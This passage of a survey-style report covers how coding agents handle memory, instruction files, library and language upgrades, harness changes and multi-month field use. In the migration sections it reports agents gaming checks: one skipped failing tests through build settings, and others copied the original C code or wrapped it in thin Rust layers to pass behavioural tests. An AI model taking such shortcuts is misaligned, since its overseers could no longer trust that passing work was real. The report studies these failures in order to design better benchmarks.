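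EvoMem also reduced the share of attempts that broke an earlier test from 9.1 to 6.3 percent, averaged over three models. But two of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, solved fewer steps with EvoMem, so they may have broken earlier tests less often because they changed less code.

The gain was larger when the environment changed but the goal stayed the same. In another part of EvoArena, the agent repeats a terminal task while file locations, commands or permissions change. For example, it must always publish a web page on the same port, but the required folder and upload rules differ between versions. EvoMem raised success on single versions from 43.6 to 46.0 percent, and the share of chains solved in full from 21.5 to 27.6 percent. Memories may be more useful here because much of the old procedure still works and the agent only has to identify which part to replace.

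### Notes on unfinished work

An agent can also keep notes on the project. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds such notes to Claude Code. The agent records its current problem and hypothesis, its decisions, the files a change may affect, and the remaining work. As the agent works, the harness gives it a short brief built from these records. When the agent changes how a function is called, the harness also searches for other code that may depend on that function.

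Zou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 37 of the ChainSWE chains, giving it all the bugs in each chain in a single request.

| | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Regressions | 16 | 23 |
| Consistency problems left at the end | 60 | 43 |
| Average time per chain | 300 seconds | 383 seconds |

The percentages correspond to about 40 and 45 bugs out of 114, so there were five more fixes with the notes, but also seven more regressions. A larger set of chains might show a different balance, but this result doesn't support using the notes to protect existing behaviour.

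While fixing sqlglot, the agent with notes had a record that related tests had passed earlier, and its instructions were to rerun them. One now failed, so the agent replaced its broad change with a narrower one that broke nothing. Plain Claude Code made a similar broad change, ran only the tests for the bug itself and caused ten regressions. In a task from another benchmark, however, the agent noted that its compression results missed the target and that more tuning might be needed, then stopped anyway. Agents in Multi-step SWE often did the same, so a record of unfinished work is useful only if something makes the agent act on it.

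### Instruction files

Many teams keep notes for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes the project's layout, its build and test commands, and the team's conventions. Developers write some of these files, and agents generate others.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md file. The agents solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks with the developers' file than with none, which could easily be chance, and about 2 points fewer with an agent-generated file, which could also be chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds of file raised costs, the generated ones by 20 to 23 percent, because the agents followed the instructions and did more searching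 and testing.

A smaller experiment on three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no gain in correctness, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. One way of supplying the context file did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

Instruction files can still be useful despite these results. One of the main reasons to write down a team's conventions is to get code that follows them, and test suites rarely check for that. Both experiments also used snapshot tasks. Such comparisons assume that the file is correct, as *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) points out, and over months that assumption often fails. Treude and Baltes found that the instruction files in 23 percent of 356 repositories referred to code that no longer existed, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). Some files are out of date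 because an agent generated them when the project began and nobody has revised them since, which *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) calls "init fossilization".

An outdated instruction can do more damage than an outdated comment, because the harness presents it to the model as something to obey. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose code stored money as whole cents, while an old rule in its instruction file required decimal numbers. Agents followed the rule and wrote arithmetic that can introduce rounding errors. For 24 days, the instruction file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted. The proposed remedy is a sentence in the user's own settings telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the instruction file. This would be the wrong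 advice for a team that has just adopted a new convention but not yet converted its old code.

### Correcting a memory

Correcting an outdated memory is harder than editing one line, because the agent may have drawn other conclusions from it. Suppose an agent working on tally notes that every expense is positive, then infers and notes that subtotals never need a minus sign. When tally later has to handle refunds, someone may correct the first note but leave the second.

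*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measures how outdated conclusions in memory affect general-purpose agents. After a fact was corrected, agents answered 90.7 percent of questions correctly if a conclusion drawn from the old fact stayed in memory, and 99.6 percent if it was removed. An unrelated note of the same length did almost no harm, so the loss came from the conclusion's content, not the added length.

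Agents can also fail to act on a correct memory. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents with various tools had the correct, most recent value in context in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30. A test that checks only whether a memory system retrieves the right facts will therefore overstate how much the system helps.

A practical way to check whether a memory or file helps a coding agent is to run the same tasks with and without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the version without the file as a permanent comparison, because a new model, a change to the harness or a substantial edit to the file can alter both the cost and how closely the agent follows the file.

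## Can agents cope with new versions of libraries and languages?

What a model learned about a library in training goes out of date when the library changes, and nobody can correct this knowledge by editing a line, as they could in an instruction file. An agent can make up for this by reading the installed library and running its code. Even so, some of the strongest agents of mid-2026 completed only about half of a set of library upgrades that required changes to a project's own code.

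### Why models confuse versions

A model learns from public code and documentation written over many years, up to its cut-off date. This text covers many versions of a popular library, often without version labels. But a project uses one version at a time. Its developers usually pin that version by recording its exact number in a file, so that every installation gets the same one. They move to another version months or years later.

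*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 files in which Python projects list their libraries, and many of the pinned versions were several years old. It also tracked the scientific libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions. Depending on the library, 33 to 71 percent of the public functions appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters across those versions. A model can therefore use a function that the project's version doesn't have yet or no longer has.

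### One change and four kinds of test

The JavaScript library glob lists the files that match a pattern. In version 8.1.0, a program does this by calling `glob.sync(path)`. In version 10.3.3, it has to import a function called `globSync` and call `globSync(path)` instead. A change like this can test four different skills:

| Skill | What the agent has to do | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for a stated version | Use `glob.sync` for version 8.1.0 and `globSync` for 10.3.3 | Run hidden tests with that version installed |
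| Avoiding deprecated calls | Choose the new function if a release still accepts both | Search the code for the old call |
| Learning a change made after training | Use `globSync` after reading about it for the first time | Run the code with the new version |
| Migrating a project | Install 10.3.3 and update every part of the program that the change affects | Run the project's updated tests |

A deprecated function or option still works, but the library's maintainers advise against it and usually plan to remove it. Code that uses it may therefore pass ordinary tests, so the grader has to check for it specifically. In one problem from *GitChameleon 2.0*, the model has to write code that draws a chart with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library, and sets the curve's smoothness. GPT-4o-mini used an option called `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.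 The benchmark's test rejects any use of `bw`.

Earlier benchmarks tested these skills less well. According to *GitChameleon 2.0*, VersiCode mostly compares the model's text with a reference answer, and CodeUpdateArena uses invented changes to real libraries. Cipollone and colleagues point out that most of the functions in LibEvolutionEval never changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated calls 25 to 38 percent of the time. These figures come from models now several generations old.

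### Does it help to state the version?

*GitChameleon 2.0* has 328 problems based on changes in 26 Python libraries. Most of the versions were already in the models' training data, so the challenge is picking the right one. The best models of 2025 solved 48 to 51 percent on the first attempt. The benchmark has no comparable problems about functions that stayed the same, so this score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from versions.

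Cipollone and colleagues compared how models performed on functions that had changed and functions that had stayed the same. Without tools, the models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and write out a function's parameters. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 percent on unchanged functions and 86.1 percent on changed ones. Qwen3.5 397B averaged 80.2 and 68.9 percent. The gap was widest for the newest releases, and this pattern held when three of the models could reason before answering.

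Some of the gap may come from limited training data rather than confusion between versions. The functions that changed include new ones, which have had less time to appear in public code.

Adding the version number to the prompt made no measurable difference, and Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious". This seems too strong, because the version number could have helped with only a small share of the answers. In the task where they tested it, 82 to 85 percent of the functions had never changed, and the grader checked only the function's name. Better evidence that models confuse versions comes from the task on parameters, where generally 6 to 14 percent of their answers belonged to another version of the same function.

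### Do documentation and running code close the gap?

In 2025, both helped, and feedback from running the code usually helped more. The table gives success rates on the hidden tests of GitChameleon 2.0.

| Model | First attempt | With library documentation | After an error report and a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
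| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The error report came from a small test that the model could see, so it also gave the model some information about the expected answer. A fairer comparison let agents run their own code without giving them that test. The success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search rose from 41.7 to 55.3 percent when it could also run code. Success rates rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool.

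Ashik and colleagues tested 11 older models on 270 library changes made after the models' training. Of the programs that used the new function, 42.6 percent ran when the model had only a short description of the change, and 66.4 percent when it also had the full documentation. Among the programs that didn't adopt the change, only 16.4 percent used the old function, while 42.1 percent left the new one out.

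These models received the documentation in the prompt, but an agent usually has to look for it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), eight models had to build programs with a library they could read. In 24 percent of the trials, the agent never opened it. One model searched only for function names it already expected, so it missed features it didn't remember. An agent is especially unlikely to check when an outdated call still runs, because no error prompts it to.

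### Upgrading a library in a real project

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could download libraries, read their documentation and run tests. Its benchmark, DepBench, has 203 upgrades from JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python projects. In each, a bot proposed a new version of a library, and a person then had to change the project's code to make it work.

The glob upgrade is one of these tasks. To confirm that a task really depends on the upgrade, Luo and colleagues ran four checks:

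1. The original project passes its tests with the old library.
2. The original code fails the updated tests with the new library.
3. The developers' repaired code passes the updated tests with the new library.
4. The repaired code fails the updated tests with the old library.

The fourth check excludes tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything.

The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3 percent) within the one-hour limit. The same model completed 99 in Codex and 70 in Claude Code. All ten combinations failed on the same 65 tasks.

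Because every agent could read documentation, the experiment can't show how much reading it helped. Copilot CLI consulted it in 18 runs and Codex in 97, yet their results were almost the same. Both read the installed library's code more often than its documentation. With added instructions to read the documentation for the right version, search for every affected call and test the result, Copilot CLI completed 115 upgrades and Codex 105. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains, and their instructions changed several behaviors at once.

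The agents may also be better at upgrades than these scores suggest, because some tests seem too strict. In one task, a library for GitLab, a code-hosting service, changed its IDs from `int` to `int64`, a larger integer type. Two agents updated part of the project but converted the IDs back to `int` in a helper function. They failed because the hidden tests expected `int64` there too. Luo and colleagues call this an incomplete migration, but the library's guide, which they quote, allows developers to convert the IDs back.

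In another task, the database ArcadeDB moves to a new version of its query engine. The old version returned a result when a program added 1 to the largest number of a certain type, but the new version reports an error. Two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old result, which the hidden test rejected because it follows the new engine's documentation. A maintainer whose users rely on the old result might have wanted that code. An instruction that only names the new version does not specify which behaviour the maintainer wants.

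*SWE-Chain* tests how well agents can maintain the library itself by writing its next release. Across 155 releases of nine Python packages, Claude Opus 4.7 made 60.8 percent of the tests for new behaviour pass. Agents could not search the web. They had one chance to fix errors that stopped the tests from running properly, which raised the average across all agents by about 5 points.

The form of the instructions also mattered. On one series of pytest releases, when Claude Opus 4.7 worked from the original release notes and linked discussions, it broke about ten old tests for every new one it made pass. When it worked from a rewritten specification that stated what to change and what to preserve, it broke about one old test for every seven new ones it made pass. The exact ratios mean little, since one mistake can break many tests. Release notes mainly list what has changed, so they may be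 poor instructions for an agent that also has to keep everything else working.

### Moving to a new version of a language

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses 228 Java projects that work with Java 8 but fail with Java 17. A migration succeeds if the project compiles, passes all its original tests and keeps its test coverage (the share of its lines that the tests run) within five percentage points of the original.

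The coverage rule catches agents that remove a problem instead of fixing it. In the DaisyDiff project, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to skip two failing tests. Overall, the model got 63.2 percent of projects to compile and pass their tests, but only 52.3 percent also passed the coverage check. The second figure may still be too high. May and colleagues examined 50 attempts and found that every fall in coverage of more than five points came from a shortcut, but many shortcuts caused smaller falls.

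*MigrationBench* (2025) also tests whether agents can move projects from Java 8 to Java 17. One of its methods updates the project's libraries first, so the agent only has to repair what the new versions break. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

### Migrations that keep the old code

FreshBrew's projects fail with Java 17 until someone changes them, so an agent has to change the code to pass. Tests of behaviour don't ensure this when the task is to replace a project's technology without changing what the program does, such as rewriting a C library in Rust. The original program already passes all of those tests, so an agent can pass by keeping or copying the old code.

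*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 migrations of whole repositories. Seven change the programming language and seven change the framework, the ready-made structure on which an application is built. Three move a program to a different platform, and three replace the tools that build it. The projects include widely used software such as the SQLite database and the zlib compression library. Agents had 6 to 30 hours for each task and could run the original program for comparison, but had no internet access.

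Three checks follow:

1. **Migration audit.** A model compares the original and the migrated code and answers questions about whether the new technology really does the work. It judges each question three times, and the majority counts. If the submission fails any question, it scores zero.
2. **Behavioural tests.** The program must give the same results as the original on thousands of recorded checks, 130,118 across the 20 tasks. One wrong result means a score of zero.
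3. **Agentic verification.** Six other agents each spend an hour looking for a difference that the fixed tests missed. To count, the difference must take the form of a test that passes on the original program and fails on the new one.

A submission that passes the first two checks scores 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6, where s is the number of verifying agents that find no difference. Hong and colleagues accept it as a complete migration only if s is 6. They ran eight models at various effort settings, for 520 runs in total:

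| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one behavioural test | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every behavioural test | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one behavioural test | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifying agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

Behavioural tests alone would have accepted 118 runs, including 30 that failed the audit. Typical tricks were copying the original C file under a new name and writing a thin layer of Rust that passes every request to the old C code.

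In five of the 30 runs, though, the agent did replace the old code, rewriting cmark, a C program that processes formatted text, in Rust. The audit rejected these versions because they followed the C code statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, which removed the safety benefit of using Rust. This is a reasonable objection to the design, but the agent had still done the rewrite. The audit also tends to be strict. Two researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and disagreed with the auditing model on 16. In 14 of those, they accepted a migration it had rejected.

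Agents broke behaviour far more often than they avoided the migration, although many came close to preserving all of it. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the behavioural tests, but only 26 percent passed them all. When moving a website from the Vue framework to React, four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one. The original home page's address ended in `/#/` and the new one's did not, which breaks old bookmarks. Requiring every test to pass makes sense if nobody will review the result. A team that can fix such a detail would get more value from these agents than the 5.4 percent acceptance rate suggests.

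The acceptance rate also depends on which agents verify the submissions. The two that used Claude Opus 5 each found a difference in more than half of the submissions they examined, compared with about a quarter for each of the other four. Without those two, Hong and colleagues would have accepted 46 runs instead of 28. If evaluators upgrade the verifying agents between years, the acceptance rate could fall even if the migrations are just as good.

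### Measuring robustness to versions

To find out how well an agent copes with different versions, an evaluator should give it the same task several times and change only the version. The starting code, the required behaviour, the time limit and the access to documentation should stay the same. The average success rate alone can hide a serious weakness, as FreshBrew's results for two target versions of Java show:

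| Model | Java 17 | Java 21 | Average | Worst case | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 49.8% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 2.5 |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 4.5% | 16.2% | 4.5% | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 | 15.9% | 12.8% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 3.1 |

On average, o3-mini does slightly better than Qwen3. But Qwen3's worst result is nearly three times as high, so someone who can't choose the target version has reason to prefer Qwen3. May and colleagues ran each task only once, but a fall from 27.8 to 4.5 percent over 228 projects is too large to be chance.

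Evaluators should also calculate the spread and the worst case across versions for each task, because overall rates can hide differences. Suppose an agent solves one half of the tasks with the first version of a library and the other half with the second. Its success rate is 50 percent with each version, but it solves no task with both.

As with whole-chain solve rates, chance alone makes the worst case look worse as the number of versions grows. A useful baseline for a test with five versions is to run each task five times with one version and compare the results.

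Cipollone and colleagues account for variation across versions in their score by subtracting half the standard deviation of a model's results on changed functions. But they can test a function only in the versions that contain it, so the set of functions differs between versions. Part of the variation may therefore reflect which functions were tested.

Keeping the same project throughout would avoid this. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) restricts a Python project's libraries to versions available on a chosen date, so all the libraries move forward together while the project's code stays the same. The benchmark uses an earlier date, when the project worked, and a later one, when it fails. An evaluator could add more later dates and start from the original code each time. To measure how upgrades build on one another, the evaluator would instead have the agent carry its repaired code from each date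 to the next.

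## What if the agent itself changes between tests?

A library test can keep a project fixed while its dependencies change, but the agent may also have changed by the time someone repeats the test. A product such as Claude Code combines a model, a harness, prompts and settings, and depends on the provider's servers. Each is updated on its own schedule. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), in seven weeks of March and April 2026 the company changed the product's default reasoning setting, introduced and fixed a bug, added and removed a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), and released a new model. A team that tested Claude Code on 1 March and 17 April would have compared two models with different prompts, perhaps without knowing it.

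This problem is older than coding agents. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, 70 percent of its answers passed, so the code had improved, but a program that expected plain code would have stopped working.

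### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server, where no provider could change it. The 50 tasks had roughly the same mix of difficulty as SWE-bench Verified, with 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard. Each release attempted every task twice, with a limit of ten minutes, for 3,500 attempts in total.

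The solve rate averaged 30.5 percent and ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with no significant trend. One of the earliest releases, 0.0.14, had the highest rate. Token use rose much more clearly, from an average of 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of roughly 70 percent.

Part of this increase came from an opening prompt that was about 8 percent longer and an agent that took 18 percent more turns. Since every turn resends the whole conversation, token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Together, they would add about 50 percent at most (1.18² × 1.08 = 1.50), so something else, such as longer output from tools, probably contributed.

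Ben Sghaier and colleagues also looked for causes in individual releases. Version 0.1.5 rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Token use rose by 52 percent from the previous day's release, while the solve rate stayed at 26 percent. The project's automated tests all passed, because they check whether the harness runs correctly, not how well the agent solves tasks or how many tokens it uses.

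These individual cases are less reliable than the overall trend. The paper gives the token increase in version 0.1.5 as 52 percent in one place and 139 percent in another, and the solve rate of version 0.5.0 as both 27 and 32.5 percent. Some of the changes in solve rate may also be due to chance. The largest improvement that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced to particular code changes was seven points. Two runs of the same release had different outcomes on 12.3 percent of tasks, which implies that one or two of the 34 steps between releases would show a change of at least seven points even if the harness had no effect.

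They also compared the results with 22 properties of each release, such as the number of commits and the share of changes that added features. Releases with more feature work tended to solve more tasks and use more tokens, while those with more bug fixes used more tokens without solving more. But from one release to the next, none of these properties significantly predicted a change in the solve rate. The links may therefore reflect how the project developed over time rather than the effect of any particular kind of work.

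The evidence about which parts of the harness are risky to change is weaker still. Ben Sghaier and colleagues single out the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages its context. But their ten components, nine properties and three outcomes form as many as 270 combinations. Chance alone would make about 13 of these look significant, and they report five significant results in one analysis and six in the other.

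The experiment shows that a newer harness can cost much more without helping a given model solve more tasks. Harness development may still be useful despite the flat solve rate. Later releases may contain features that help only newer models, and the ten-minute limit may have hurt releases that take more turns.

### When does the harness matter?

Other comparisons suggest that the effect of a harness depends on the model and the task. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. No harness was consistently best. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the result of 13 percent of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual 35 or 36 when run in a Claude Code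 release from a year earlier.

On the larger set of 445 tasks, however, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when an answer reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about as well in OpenCode as in the other harnesses on the same tasks, so changing the harness can lower one model's score while barely changing another's.

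The harness can matter much more when the context is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context and gave it 169 tasks. The model solved 43 when the harness supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work.

Token use also varies more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. A team that records only success rates could miss the main effect of an update to its agent.

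### What the providers' tests missed

Users complained about Claude Code for weeks in early 2026, and some cancelled their subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Results of Anthropic's checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers and much shorter waits |
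| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| New prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | No regression in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic knew that lower effort would make answers slightly worse, but misjudged how much users would mind. The reasoning bug was harder to find because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. A benchmark that starts a new session for each task and runs it without a break would never trigger the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it harder to reproduce. The original tests for the prompt change were too narrow. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3 percent drop for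 both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

None of these changes affected the API, the service through which other programs use the models. A researcher who tested the same models through the API with a different harness would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier incident in which three server bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the company had not deliberately changed the models. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and their later messages were likely to go there too. The other two bugs disrupted how the model's words were chosen, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters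 in English answers or obvious syntax errors in code.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The results were also too noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

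OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and that a sampling bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users were connecting more outside tools, so part of the change may have come from how people used the product.

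These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But they describe faults in places that an ordinary benchmark of the model would not test.

### Pinning versions and repeating anchor tasks

A team that wants to follow an agent over several months can take these steps:

1. **Record the whole configuration.** Save the exact model and harness versions, the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the other settings and the available tools with every result. If the agent updates its own memory, save a copy of that too.
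2. **Pin the versions.** Turn off automatic updates and request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one.
3. **Choose anchor tasks.** These are a fixed set of tasks, each with a saved copy of the repository and the same tests every time.
4. **Run them at every release.** Repeat them at regular intervals between releases as well, because servers can change without an announcement.
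5. **Run the old version alongside the new one.** If both do worse than last month, the cause is probably something they share, such as the provider's servers.
6. **Cross the versions.** If both the model and the harness have changed, test each model with each harness.

Pinning has limits. A customer can't pin a provider's servers, and the bugs of 2025 affected people who kept using the same model. An old harness version may also be incompatible with a newer model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, used Claude Code 2.1.206 for its original runs, but that version could not run the newer Claude Opus 5. The benchmark used version 2.1.220 for that model alone and recorded the exception. The Opus 5 results therefore differ from the others in both model and harness version.

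The Codex team used fixed tests this way when it ran its evaluations on every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onwards. Version 0.45 performed equally well and used about 10 percent fewer tokens, so the team could rule out that release as a cause of the complaints.

The more anchor tasks there are, the smaller the change they can detect. Liu and Han calculate that one run of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. By the same reasoning, detecting a 3-point drop that reliably would take about 1,200 tasks. A smaller set can still catch large changes in cost, such as the jump in token use in Qwen Code 0.1.5.

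The tasks should also reflect how people use the agent, so some should involve long conversations, sessions that resume after a break, and several requests on the same code. Adding a few new tasks each round would help show whether a new model has memorized the old ones, but the team should score the new tasks separately to keep the anchor score comparable.

### Separating the model from the harness

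Suppose a team's agent solved 50 percent of its anchor tasks in January and 64 percent in June, after updates to both the model and the harness. To find out where the 14 points came from, the team also runs the two combinations that it never used in practice. The scores here are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
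| New model | 56% | 64% | +8 points |
| Effect of the new model | +6 points | +16 points | |

Taking the old model in the old harness as the starting point, the change divides as follows:

- model effect = 56 − 50 = +6
- harness effect = 48 − 50 = −2
- interaction = 64 − 56 − 48 + 50 = +10
- total = 6 − 2 + 10 = +14

The interaction is the part of the change that appears only when the new model and the new harness are used together. For example, the new harness might include a tool that only the new model uses well. If the team had tested the new harness only with the old model, it would have concluded that the harness update was slightly harmful.

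The same 14 points can also be divided using averages. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of agents on medical tasks, defines a model's effect as its average score across all harnesses minus the overall average. In the example, the new model averages 60 percent and the old one 49, a difference of 11 points. The new harness averages 56 percent and the old one 53, a difference of 3. These differences add up to 14. The interaction cancels out of the total, so it is reported separately.

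Both divisions are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. For a team that has to keep the old model, the relevant figure is the 2 points it would lose by updating the harness. Someone who wants to know how much the model matters across both harnesses can use the average of 11 points. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate either figure.

An interaction can also change which model looks better, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found such reversals within benchmarks when the harness changed. But the estimate of an interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than a comparison of two. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Two versions each of the model, harness, prompt and reasoning setting make 16, so a team may have to start with the parts that changed most.

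In a chain of tasks, the old and new agents must also inherit the same code. If tally's developer updates the agent after version 4, both should build version 5 from the same saved copy of the repository.

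## What do real projects and developers show over months?

Field studies of coding agents are harder to interpret than benchmarks, which can hold the model, the harness and the starting code fixed. In a working project all of these change, and people decide which tasks to give an agent and which of its changes to keep. But only field studies can show what happens when people review an agent's code, use it and build on it.

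The evidence so far is mixed. In a randomised experiment, developers had no more trouble extending AI-assisted code than other code, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate slowdown. Open-source projects that adopted the Cursor code editor became more complex, and their extra output lasted only about two months. Agent-written code that maintainers accepted doesn't seem to need changing sooner than human-written code.

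### People who inherit AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* describes an experiment in which people, rather than agents, did the later work. Developers first added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, which produced 39 working solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without. Then 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. This is like giving version 4 of tally to a stranger to build version 5 by hand. Of the 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers.

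| | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending other code (35 people) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth at the end | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for time includes the possibility that AI-assisted code takes 38 minutes longer, or about a fifth. The researchers wanted 128 people for the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and only a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one.

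Developers in the second phase received code at random, but those in the first phase chose whether to use AI, and more of the AI users were beginners in Java. An analysis that adjusted for the first developer's skill also found no significant effect of AI use on the second developer's time. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If difficult code made some of them give up, the recorded times would not reflect it. About half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

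There was one possible warning sign in the code itself. Of the people extending AI-assisted code, 55 percent made an already complicated function worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. But those working on the other code created new complicated functions more often, so the overall scores came out about the same. (Markus Borg, who led the experiment, works at CodeScene, the company behind the CodeHealth metric.)

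The result fits Pan and colleagues' finding that agents did no worse on their own code when it passed all earlier tests. Every solution in this experiment had also passed its acceptance tests. The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about code written without a person guiding or reading it. It also covered only one follow-on change, so it could not have shown a gradual decline like the one in SlopCodeBench.

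### Two trials of how long the work takes

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each project had about 1.1 million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether developers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

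The developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

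The trial suggests why models of that period didn't save these developers time, even though they did well on benchmarks. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents often got the main functionality right but left out documentation, tests or the project's code style. A benchmark that only runs hidden tests would count many of those attempts as successes, but a developer has to add the missing parts before the change can be merged. The developers also had less to gain from help because they knew their code so well. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, though Becker and colleagues warn that such comparisons between small groups are only suggestive.

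METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

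The returning group's estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup, although the new interval includes zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, nonetheless describes the estimate as essentially unchanged.

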